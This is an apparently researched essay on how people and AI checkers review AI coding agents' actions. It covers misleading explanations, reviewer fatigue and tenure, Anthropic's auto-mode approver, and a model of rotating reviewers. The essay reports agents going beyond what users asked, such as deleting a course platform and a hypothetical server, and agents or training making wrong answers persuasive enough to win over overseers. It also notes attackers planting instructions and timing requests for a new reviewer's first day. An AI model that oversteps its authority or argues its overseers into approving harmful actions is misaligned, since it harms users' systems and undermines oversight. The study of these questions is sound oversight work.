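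In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues tested the effect of wrong explanations. They asked 136 people, classified by a test as 83 experts and 53 non-experts, to identify 12 birds from photographs, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six. The AI justified its answer with either a written description or three photographs of supposedly similar birds, and some of these explanations didn't fit the answer. Mismatched descriptions reduced the non-experts' accuracy from 49% to 43%, and mismatched photographs from 49% to 37%. The experts still did better than the AI alone.

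But a coherent explanation for a wrong answer misled the experts. When they had first named the right bird and the AI named another, they kept their answer 57% of the time if at least two of the three photographs didn't show the AI's species, but only 29% of the time if all three did. The experts apparently took the mismatch as a warning, whereas non-experts showed no significant difference. The explanation for deleting orders-2 is coherent, so a veteran would find no such warning in it either and would have to rely on knowing about accounting. Even that knowledge may go unused, a risk that *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) states in its title.

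Morrison and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations, from "might be" to "definitely", and found no significant effect on how appropriately people relied on the AI. Asking an agent to use less confident wording may therefore achieve little.

Incorrect explanations can also do lasting harm. In an experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people classified architectural styles with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations lowered their performance during the task and their ability to do it alone afterwards. This is a particular danger for a system novice, who may learn the company's systems largely from the agent's requests. If a new reviewer learns from the first week's explanations that quiet servers are no longer needed, they may still believe it after the company starts hiding the explanations.

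### Training that rewards convincing answers

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people can rate an answer highly because it is convincing, even if it is wrong. In 2024, Wen and colleagues showed that this kind of training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators without making the model better at the task, though the models they used are now old.

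Later work has mostly examined how explanations affect readers. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found what its title states. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who had no means of checking the AI's answers, which is close to a system novice's position. Both the reasoning traces a model generates on the way to an answer and the explanations it writes afterwards made people accept more answers, whether or not they were correct. The traces are also an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer. This shows that the danger to readers remains, but not whether today's training still has the effect found in 2024.

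Only dual explanations, which argue both for and against the answer, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For orders-2, the case against might be that a seven-day check would miss anything that runs monthly. A newcomer who read that would still not know about accounting, but would know to ask whether anything runs monthly.

### An approver that never sees the prose

Anthropic has gone further and hidden the agent's explanations from the approver altogether. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an option in which an AI model, instead of a person, approves the riskier actions of Anthropic's coding agent. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's exact commands. It doesn't see anything the agent wrote about its actions, because the agent could talk it into a bad decision, for instance by arguing that the user had already implicitly approved the action.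 The system also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker could have planted instructions there.

Anthropic tested alternative versions of the checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker did worse when it was also given the agent's messages and the material the agent had read. When given only commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The released version missed 17% of the 52, or about nine, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

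This evidence for hiding the prose is encouraging but not conclusive. Anthropic gives no figures for the alternatives, and it removed the agent's messages and the outside material together, so the improvement may have come partly from removing the outside material. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change is not permission to overwrite the project's history.

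### AI overseers that became too suspicious

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues found a different effect in AI overseers, which rejected more correct recommendations when given elaborate explanations. They gave five language models 19 restaurant-choosing tasks, each with a correct and an incorrect recommendation, and collected 4,551 judgements. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they had no account of how the assistant had reached them, and 60% when they had a detailed account of its checks. They caught at least 99% of the incorrect ones in both cases.

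In about 60% of the wrongful rejections, the overseer complained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a customer review described. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint, but more detailed accounts still led to more wrongful rejections in three of the models. The two Anthropic models changed much less.

There are good reasons to doubt that people behave like this. If they did, an agent's long explanations would make its reviewers too strict and pose little risk to newcomers. But the researchers had told the models that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence. A model can check every claim in a long account without getting tired, while 87% of Spillner and colleagues' participants missed a direct instruction in a short one. The review that exposed each error was always on the screen, whereas nothing on the screen would expose the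 mistake about orders-2. The experiment had no human participants, and in the tutoring study written reasoning had the opposite effect on people, who rejected fewer correct verdicts.

The result matters more if the ticket company has an AI checker screen requests before its human reviewer sees them. A checker that flags too much would fill the newcomer's queue with harmless requests, with the few dangerous ones hidden among them.

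### Could a newcomer work from the same view?

If the new reviewer saw only the instruction to run a routine check and the command to delete orders-2, they would probably notice that nobody had asked for a deletion. They wouldn't need to know the company's history to notice this, and the agent's explanation wouldn't be there to distract them. But if an engineer had told the agent to clear out whatever the migration left behind, the deletion would look authorised, and the new reviewer would have no way to tell that orders-2 was not a leftover.

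Anthropic's checker gets context from more than twenty rules about what to block, and each user can add a list of systems they trust. A newcomer could use something similar, such as an inventory of what each server does and who owns it. Even with the rules and the list, Anthropic does not offer the checker as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The evidence on approval screens also suggests that people need more facts. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the screen also showed the details of the action, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps. The best screen contained the same facts but organised them around their combined effect. None of this information had to come from the agent's own explanation, so a company could show it and still hide the explanation. But the experiment did not vary the explanation,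 so it doesn't show what effect hiding it would have.

Removing the AI's recommendation without supplying more knowledge may even harm novices. In *Can Less Be More?*, De Vries, Franke and Schrills compared software that recommended and defended a diagnosis of a child's broken arm with software that only gave feedback on the user's own ideas. They thought novices, but not experts, relied too much on the feedback-only software when it was wrong. The evidence is weak because the study had 21 participants and found no significant differences.

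A reasonable compromise is to show the agent's explanation only after the reviewer has entered a provisional decision. The screen would first show the user's instruction, the exact command and the facts about orders-2, including its owner and a year of connections. The company's own software would fetch these facts under a fixed rule, because an agent that chose the records could again choose a week that looked quiet.

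Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked it less. In their own data, each doubling of the time someone spent on a first choice reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 18%. That resistance applies to good advice as well as bad, and it helps little if the first choice was a guess, so reviewers need to see the facts before they decide.

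A separate monitor could still read the explanations hidden from the approver. Anthropic points out that an agent's reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. The ticket company could also record every case in which the explanation turned a refusal into an approval. If it planted errors in the queue, it could then see whether newcomers changed their minds more often than veterans did when the agent was wrong.

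## What do records of people approving AI agents show?

Much of the evidence so far comes from auditors, doctors and volunteers judging an AI's answers. Coding agents now provide more direct evidence. Claude Code, the agent that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform, asked for permission by default before many of its actions until August 2026, when Anthropic changed the default for most subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts.

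Refusing few requests doesn't prove that reviewers were careless, because most requests are harmless. You can't tell good reviewers from bad ones by counting refusals unless you know which requests were dangerous.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic avoided this problem by planting a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated checker, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

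The testers added almost nothing to the checker, catching six commands that it allowed. The checker caught 800 that the testers approved. If either could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in an announcement that the checker would become the default for most subscribers. The outside firm recorded the answers, which reduces the risk of biased counting but not of a biased choice of commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so the comparison covers only one kind of mistake. The developer Simon Willison finds it believable that people tire of confirming actions, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the checker still let through 11% of the commands. He also wants independent confirmation of the company's wider security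 claims.

The testers were working in an unfamiliar environment, much like a rotated reviewer on the first day. But the study had no comparison group of people who knew that environment. Such people might have refused 14% of the commands or 60%, so the study can't show how much inexperience weakens oversight.

It does suggest that inexperience was not the testers' main problem. A competent developer could have recognised that the command was dangerous without knowing anything about the environment. Most of the testers probably didn't read it properly, or didn't care because none of their own work was at risk. The request to delete orders-2 is harder to judge because nothing in its text reveals the danger. A newcomer might approve it even when paying full attention, and probably would when paying as little attention as the testers did.

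People with no software background can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

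They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. The prompts were in plain language, the subject was everyday life, and each person made only 18 decisions, which took about eight seconds each. More than a third of the actions were bad, so refusing one was not unusual. Any of these advantages could explain the difference, but together they suggest that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on what newcomers can catch.

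Cutting the number of prompts didn't help by itself. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to people for review. Those people approved 46% of the bad actions, versus 40% in the group that saw every action. A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, mostly telling the assistant to ask first, and then approved 67% of the bad actions it asked about. Yan did not assign everyone to these groups at random, but the results don't support the idea that people will read carefully once they have less to read.

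### Tiredness and tenure

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or boredom is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but people who approve everything quickly also get through more prompts, so they may have made up a larger share of the testers who reached 50.

If tiredness is the cause, the remedy is a shorter shift rather than a shorter term. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 prompts in a sitting and catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first half and 5% in the second, for an average of 11%. Two reviewers who took 50 each would catch 17%, and both could keep the job for years. Replacing the reviewer every month would not help, because each successor would tire in the same way. This calculation assumes that a break restores attention, which the study did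 not test. The ticket company's reviewer gets only 20 requests a day, so they would not reach 50 unless they also answered prompts from their own coding agent.

The best data on how reviewing changes with tenure come from Yu and colleagues, who followed 400 people over seven months and 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had proposed for open-source projects. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last tenth. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but Yu and colleagues attribute this to longer queues rather than slower reading.

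Approval of the agents' code depended more on how many reviews a person had already done than on the date, which is hard to explain by improvements in the code alone. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to reduce their comments most. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality. A reviewer who had learned where an agent usually goes wrong might also approve more and comment less.

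The decline among Anthropic's testers is therefore more worrying. They missed dangerous commands more often later in a session, while the open-source reviewers are only known to have approved more over time. Rotation would bring back the low approval rate of a reviewer's early weeks, but nobody knows how many of those early objections were correct.

Deadlines can make reviewers careless regardless of how tired or experienced they are. In the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. But one developer in the accompanying interviews described reading nothing at all when there were three hours left to deliver something, and a newcomer would be under the same pressure.

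### Why people reject plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take a single action.

One likely reason is that a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge. Plans and marked-up file changes give the user the most information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a command to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains.

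The 39% is not a detection rate, though, since a rejected plan may have been perfectly safe. People can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and changing it takes little effort before any work has started.

Even so, a newcomer may find it easier to spot a mistake in a plan than in a single command. Suppose the ticket company's agent proposed deleting every server that had been idle for seven days. A database engineer who had joined that morning might well ask about jobs that run monthly. A command to delete one server called orders-2 is less likely to prompt that question, because it doesn't include the rule the agent used to choose the server.

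The approval figures also omit actions that run without a permission prompt. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point either turned them off or disabled prompts for certain kinds of commands. A new reviewer who takes over an account with such settings may assume that serious actions will still require approval.

### More freedom and more interruptions

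Users turn off approval more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

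Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed their method from approving every step to watching for signs of trouble, and that they have a better sense of when to step in. Alternatively, they may have grown lax. In that case, they no longer check actions in advance, and they interrupt more only because they notice more problems after the agent has gone wrong.

The rise in interruptions could happen without any change in how closely people watch. When an agent stops for approval, its user can object without interrupting, so interruptions should be more common when it runs freely. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21% in sessions without it, however experienced they are. New users, who run 20% of their sessions without manual approval, would then interrupt 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% of turns. Experienced users, who run 40% of theirs that way,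 would interrupt 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%. A gap that wide between the two kinds of session seems unlikely, so the shift away from manual approval probably explains only part of the increase.

Anthropic lists other possible causes, such as experienced users taking on harder tasks. At the time of the study, new users started with approval on by default, so some of them may not have changed the setting yet. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

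The number of interruptions is a poor measure of their quality. In the robot experiment reported in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, usually at an obvious sign such as the robot stalling near a wall. The experienced operators gave the robot longer to recover and stepped in closer to the point of failure. Whether waiting longer is better depends on how much harm a failure would do, so it is sensible with a stalled robot but not with an agent that is about to delete a database.

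People can also object often and still let security flaws through. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share their records. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns and complained about or corrected the result of another 46%. They did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all of the code as when user and agent wrote it together. Yet an automated scan found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote nearly alone, compared with 0.15 in the joint work. The paper does not break down the records by users' experience, and early adopters who publish their sessions may not be typical.

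There is better evidence that knowing the subject helps people direct an agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to rate how well users seemed to understand their task, as distinct from how long they had used the tool, in about 400,000 sessions. Novices' sessions ended in a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp. When a session ran into trouble, the rates were 4% for novices and 15% for experts. The rating considered whether users corrected the agent, so the link may be partly circular, and finishing a task differs from refusing a dangerous action. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a replacement reviewer needs a working knowledge of databases more than mastery of them.

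### How experienced developers check

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and most said that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put their effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result. To prepare, they wrote instructions, listed things that the agent must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the task into small pieces.

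The developers reviewed the agent's work more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of code for an established system, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This supports the more favourable reading, that experienced people save their attention for high-stakes work.

But they also took shortcuts that could let a serious mistake through. They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries and code for anything that looked odd. These checks would not save orders-2, because the agent would follow its plan exactly, the tests would pass unless one of them ran accounting's monthly report, and the summary would look tidy.

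The shortcut most relevant to rotation was that these experienced programmers trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. An experienced engineer who takes over the ticket company's queue may likewise trust the agent on the company's unfamiliar servers, and may feel thorough while doing so.

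Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at the same technology company as the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when these developers gave agents fairly small tasks. People who now leave an agent running for an hour may watch it more, or they may have stopped watching.

In Dhanorkar and colleagues' account, developers also did much of their checking before the agent proposed anything, so a reviewer who sees only the approval queue misses much of that checking. If an earlier reviewer at the ticket company had put orders-2 on a list of servers that the agent may not delete, the server would be safe even if a later reviewer was careless. A newcomer who only answers prompts cannot prevent the request this way, and may not know that the list exists.

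### Telling judgement from carelessness

Choosing between the two readings of Anthropic's usage data requires knowing which actions were harmful. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 turns are harmful, and that new users interrupt 50 turns and stop 4 of the harmful ones, while experienced users interrupt 90. Anthropic's figures would be the same whether experienced users stopped 7 harmful turns, which would mean they had become better at catching them, or only 2, which would mean they had grown lax.

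Anthropic has compared how much harm gets through with manual approval and with an automated checker, but it has not broken the results down by users' experience. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated checker. Users chose which to use, and an AI model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. Grading a random sample of sessions the same way, then sorting them by the user's experience and the task's difficulty, would give better evidence on the two readings. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would also show whether they had changed or had always been trusting.

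A test should include sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval, since experienced users prefer them. The researchers could plant a simulated harmful action and record whether the user stopped it in time. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so even an alert user has little time to react. A user who notices that orders-2 is gone and interrupts the next step would count as attentive in Anthropic's figures, but the refund records would already be lost.

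Anthropic could measure the effect of inexperience directly by repeating its experiment with developers who had spent several months in the test environment and others who arrived that day. Half of each group would get a command that any developer should recognise as dangerous, and the other half would get one that looked harmless to anyone who didn't know the environment, as the orders-2 request does. If the experienced developers did better only on the second kind of command, the difference would come from knowing the system. If they did worse on the first kind, months of routine prompts had probably made them less attentive.

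## How long should a reviewer serve?

A company has to choose a term before anyone has run the experiments that would show how tenure affects approvals. The choice depends on a trade-off between learning and capture, which a small model can illustrate. The model can't estimate the right term for a real approval queue, because nobody has measured how fast reviewers lose their independence to an AI.

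### Skill rises while independence falls

In the model, a new reviewer starts with low skill, improves quickly at first and then levels off. Skill is the share of dangerous requests that a reviewer would refuse while still independent of the agent. Each month the agent wins over a small, constant fraction of the reviewers who are still independent, and they catch nothing from then on. When a reviewer's term ends, an independent newcomer with a beginner's skill takes over.

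In symbols, skill after *t* months is

*s*(*t*) = *S* − (*S* − *s*₀) × e^(−*t*/*L*),

where *s*₀ is the newcomer's skill, *S* is the level that skill approaches and *L* sets the speed of learning. A reviewer closes 63% of the gap between *s*₀ and *S* in *L* months and 95% of it in 3*L* months. The chance of still being independent is e^(−*ct*), where *c* is the monthly rate of capture. Expected detection at any moment is the product of the two, and its average over a term of *T* months is

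*D*(*T*) = (1/*T*) × [*S*(1 − e^(−*cT*))/*c* − (*S* − *s*₀)(1 − e^(−*kT*))/*k*], with *k* = *c* + 1/*L*.

Suppose that *s*₀ is 0.20, *S* is 0.45, *L* is 6 months and *c* is 0.02 a month. The values of *s*₀ and *S* are close to how often the least and most experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were right when the advice was wrong, while *L* and *c* are invented. The most experienced radiologists had practised for many years, so learning within months is more plausible for a database engineer who is new to the company than for someone new to databases.

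| Term | Average detection | Reviewers captured by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.22 | 2% |
| 3 months | 0.25 | 6% |
| 6 months | 0.27 | 11% |
| 12 months | 0.30 | 21% |
| 18 months | 0.31 | 30% |
| 24 months | 0.30 | 38% |
| 36 months | 0.28 | 51% |
| 60 months | 0.24 | 70% |

The best term is about 18 months, but anything from one to two years is nearly as good. Three-month terms do about as well as five-year terms, for opposite reasons. If 20 of the ticket company's next 1,000 requests are dangerous, reviewers serving one-month terms would stop about four of them, and reviewers serving 18-month terms would stop about six.

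Expected detection peaks at 0.33 after about ten months, but it makes sense to keep the reviewer for about another eight because a replacement would start at 0.20. The reviewer is worth keeping as long as their next month is likely to be better than an average month under the whole policy, and with these numbers that stops being true at around month 18.

### What changes the best term

The table below changes one assumption at a time.

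| Change | Best term | Detection at the best term | Detection with one-month terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Capture five times as fast (*c* = 0.10) | 4 months | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Capture a twelfth as fast (*c* = 0.0017) | 65 months | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Captured reviewers still catch half as much as independent ones | 30 months | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Learning three times as fast (*L* = 2) | 11 months | 0.36 | 0.25 |
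| Learning half as fast (*L* = 12) | 22 months | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Newcomers start at 0.35 | 7 months | 0.36 | 0.35 |

The rate of capture matters most, and companies know least about it. When capture is fast, the best term is about four months, but that is only slightly better than constant replacement because reviewers never have time to become good at the job. Keeping the 18-month term would reduce average detection to 0.16.

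Very short terms are best only under an extreme assumption. At the start of a term, learning adds (*S* − *s*₀)/*L* to detection each month and capture removes *c* × *s*₀. The shortest possible term is therefore best only if *c* exceeds (*S* − *s*₀)/(*L* × *s*₀) = 0.25/1.2, or about 0.21, which means the agent would have to win over nearly a fifth of its independent reviewers every month.

Evidence from auditing hints at a much slower decline. In Singer and Zhang's study, misstatements lasted about 2% longer for each extra year of the auditor's tenure, up to ten years. If errors that last 2% longer mean a detection rate 2% lower, which is a very rough conversion, the monthly rate of decline is about 0.0017 and the best term is more than five years. Auditors were also learning about their clients over those years, so they may have lost independence faster than this combined figure suggests.

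The model also depends on capture being gradual, and the persuasion experiments give some reason to think that an AI's influence is immediate. Suppose the agent wins over 30% of people on their first day and never wins over anyone else. Average detection would then be 0.15 with one-month terms, 0.26 with 18-month terms and 0.30 with five-year terms, because rotation would lose skill without reducing capture.

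A company with one permanent reviewer would still face a 30% chance that the reviewer catches nothing for years, but it could discover this by seeding errors, without a rotation schedule. An independent newcomer with a detection rate of 0.20 would miss 20 seeded errors in a row only about 1% of the time, so a reviewer who did so would deserve a closer look in the first weeks. Capture may be harder to spot in practice, since a reviewer could trust the agent about idle servers and remain strict about everything else.

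### How long reviewers take to learn

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to have new investigators inspecting American drug factories independently within 18 months, according to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Officials said that investigators typically need two to three years before they can inspect foreign factories alone. GAO puts training at up to a year for the FDA's separate group of investigators who check clinical research.

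If people start working alone once they have closed 95% of the gap in skill, a year before working alone implies an *L* of 4 months, 18 months implies 6, and two to three years implies 8 to 12. The invented value of 6 months is therefore not absurd. But these periods come from managers' judgements about when people are ready, not from measured detection rates. Inspecting a factory abroad alone also takes skills other than spotting defects.

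Code review gives a more direct measure and suggests that people learn different things at different speeds. Across about 1.5 million comments at Microsoft, people reviewing a file for the first time made useful comments 32–37% of the time, compared with 65–71% for people who had reviewed that file before. The improvement levelled off after about five reviews. Learning the company took longer. New hires improved most over their first nine months and changed little after a year. At the ticket company, a reviewer might likewise learn what one server does from a handful of requests but need most of a year to learn which departments depend on which servers.

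However, a comment's usefulness is different from whether the reviewer detected a problem. A classifier judged usefulness, relying heavily on whether the author then changed the nearby code, and it tended to rate questions as not useful. Some newcomers' questions deserve a better score. For example, asking "Who still uses orders-2?" might prevent the loss of the refund records even if the agent's code doesn't change.

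The evidence from mammography is harder to fit to the model. In American records of 1.6 million screening mammograms, radiologists without specialist breast training raised fewer false alarms with each of their first three years of practice, but did not get measurably better or worse at finding cancers. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* describes a similar pattern among 28 radiologists who read the same 200 mammograms. Those who didn't routinely read mammograms found 84% of the cancers and correctly cleared 56% of the healthy women, compared with 85% and 66% for routine readers.

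If approvals worked this way, *s*₀ would equal *S*, rotation would not reduce detection, and even slow capture would justify short terms. Rotation would instead lead to more wrongful refusals, which the model leaves out. There is good reason to expect approvals to work differently. An unsure reviewer has an agent's explanation for approving and a colleague waiting for the work. A mammogram doesn't come with an argument that it is normal, and a radiologist who is unsure can call the patient back for another test.

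Training can raise a newcomer's starting skill or speed up learning, and both are valuable in the model. If reviewers start at 0.35, one-month terms average 0.35 and the best term only 0.36, so the company could rotate reviewers almost as often as it liked. Some evidence suggests that thorough preparation can achieve this. In the American mammogram records, radiologists who had completed specialist breast training showed no learning curve when they began to practise.

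Shorter courses are less effective. *Radiographers supporting radiologists in the interpretation of screening mammography* tested radiographers, who normally take the images, after six months of full-time training in interpreting them. They found a median of 73.3% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 49.5% of the women without cancer. American radiologists who had read the same films in ordinary practice found 86.7% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 38.9% of the women without cancer. The radiologists' cancer figure comes from only 15 cases, so the difference in false alarms is more reliable.

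Training may also make people more willing to object without making them better at telling good from bad. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that after radiologists worked through one set of practice cases with immediate feedback, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher on the next set, but their specificity (the share of healthy cases they cleared) was 18.5% lower. Their overall score for separating cancers from healthy cases fell. The ticket company could miss a similar decline if it judged a training course only by how many seeded errors its graduates refused.

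Training a new reviewer also takes up someone else's time. FDA officials told GAO that experienced investigators complete inspections less efficiently because they are teaching new ones. Between the start of fiscal 2022 and June 2024, the agency hired 105 people and lost 105, in a pool of about 230 positions. In fiscal 2023 it carried out 36% fewer drug inspections than in 2019, partly because of reduced investigator capacity. The model doesn't account for time spent training. If the ticket company used one-month terms, an engineer would spend part of every month teaching a new reviewer.

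The model's one-year terms look almost ideal, but a year can be too short for a job that takes a long time to master. *A Study on Job Rotation in Civil Service* found that South Korean officials at director level and above stayed in a post for only about a year on average, and attributed their low expertise to this short tenure.

### How economists model the same choice

Economists have built richer models of this trade-off, though most compare rotation with no rotation and do not look for a best number of months. Lu and Sivaramakrishnan (2009), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation*, weigh a "fresh look" against "poor knowledge". In their model, auditors lean towards caution or leniency, and companies look for an auditor with the bias they want. Compulsory rotation leads some companies to invest more efficiently and others less. A manager who is tired of refusals might similarly look for a more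 lenient reviewer for an AI agent, though the agent doesn't usually choose its own.

Cheynel and Zhou (2024) estimated a model of competition between audit firms and then simulated a rotation rule. Longer tenure made audits better and cheaper to produce, and the rule increased switching costs and misstatements. Clients also began to leave their auditors before the limit, because a relationship with an end date was worth less to them. The ticket company might likewise not bother to train a reviewer who will leave in three months. The simple model leaves this out, because it assumes that newcomers learn at the same speed however soon they will leave.

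Other theories favour limits. Marinovic and Szydlowski (2022), in *Monitoring with career concerns*, treat a monitor's skill as something that takes effort to maintain. In their model, the person under supervision misbehaves partly to discourage the monitor, who stops maintaining that skill once it becomes clear that misbehaviour is going undetected. Term limits weaken this incentive to misbehave. Monitors who serve for a long time also come to accept bribes, so capture grows with tenure as a result of the participants' incentives rather than by assumption. For AI agents, discouragement is more relevant than bribery. A reviewer who keeps hearing about harmful actions they approved may stop trying, even if the agent never intended to discourage them.

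In *Job Transfer and Influence Activities*, Eguchi studies workers who can spend their time seeking private benefits through influence, and finds that employers should move them more often when their performance is harder to measure. A reviewer's performance is very hard to measure, since a reviewer on a two-week term may see only four dangerous requests. On this reasoning, a company that doesn't test its reviewers should use shorter terms, and one that tests them with enough planted errors can use longer ones. Choi and Thum, who model corruption over time, also find that rotating officials helps in particular circumstances.

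Whether a term can be renewed may matter as much as its length. Schelker (2009), in *Auditor Terms and Term Limits in the Public Sector*, compared the public auditors of US states. The results for term length were ambiguous, but states whose auditors faced a binding term limit had better credit ratings. States that adopt limits may also be better run in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. Still, a reviewer whose reappointment depends on the manager in charge of the agent has a reason to be agreeable, however long the term is.

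Companies can also slow capture without moving anyone. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes customs agencies that assign inspectors to shipments at random. Suppose the ticket company split its requests at random between two reviewers. If learning and capture both depend on the number of requests a person reads, both would take twice as long, so the best term would double to three years and average detection would stay at 0.31. But if the reviewers kept learning at the old speed by running databases for the rest of the day, only capture would slow. The best term would then be a little over two years and average detection would rise to 0.34.

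### Mistakes that outlast a term

The model counts only what a reviewer refuses at the time, so it excludes any benefit from what a handover reveals. According to Singapore Management University, Chinese auditors made more corrections around a change of partner because an incoming partner who finds the previous audit unsatisfactory may tell others in the firm, so the departing partner has a reputation to protect. If expecting a successor raised a reviewer's detection by a fifth in the last three months of each term, the best term would fall from 18 months to about 15. The effect is small because a long-serving reviewer already catches more than a newcomer does in the months after a handover.

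The case for shorter terms is stronger when a mistake keeps causing harm. If a reviewer mistakenly gives an agent permanent permission to delete servers at a random point in a term, a successor will take over half a term later on average. That is nine months with 18-month terms and six weeks with three-month terms. The shorter term helps only if successors check old permissions and recognise bad ones, and a novice may do neither. The company could get the same benefit by keeping the reviewer in place and having an experienced colleague review the agent's permissions every three months.

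A rotation rule may also change how quickly reviewers learn to trust the agent, but the model uses the same *c* for every term. In Bowlin and colleagues' experiment, rotation made auditors more or less trusting depending on the question they were considering. A newcomer who relaxes because someone else will soon take over could come to trust the agent more readily than a permanent reviewer would.

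Averages are a reasonable guide if dangerous requests arrive at random and each does about the same harm, but not if an agent, or an attacker directing it, can choose when to ask. With the original numbers, expected detection is 0.20 on a newcomer's first day and doesn't fall that low again until about 40 months into the job. For any shorter term, detection is lowest at the handover, so someone who wanted to get rid of orders-2 would do well to wait for a new reviewer's first day. More frequent rotation creates more of these opportunities.

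Leaving the deletion of orders-2 to one person would be unsafe however long the reviewer's term. Even at the ten-month peak, the reviewer in this model approves two out of three dangerous requests.

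## Can reviewers rotate without being novices?

How much a replacement reviewer knows on arrival depends on how the company prepares them. Auditors and nuclear inspectors prepare successors in several ways. Most of these reduce the successor's independence to some degree, because the quickest way to learn a job is from the person who has been doing it, and that person may have come to trust the wrong things.

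### A pool of trained reviewers

The ticket company could draw every reviewer from a pool of engineers who already know databases. No reviewer would then be new to the subject, and the engineers would keep up their knowledge of the system if they worked on the same servers between terms. The factory audits are good evidence for a pool, because auditors' experience in the job made several times as much difference as being new to the factory.

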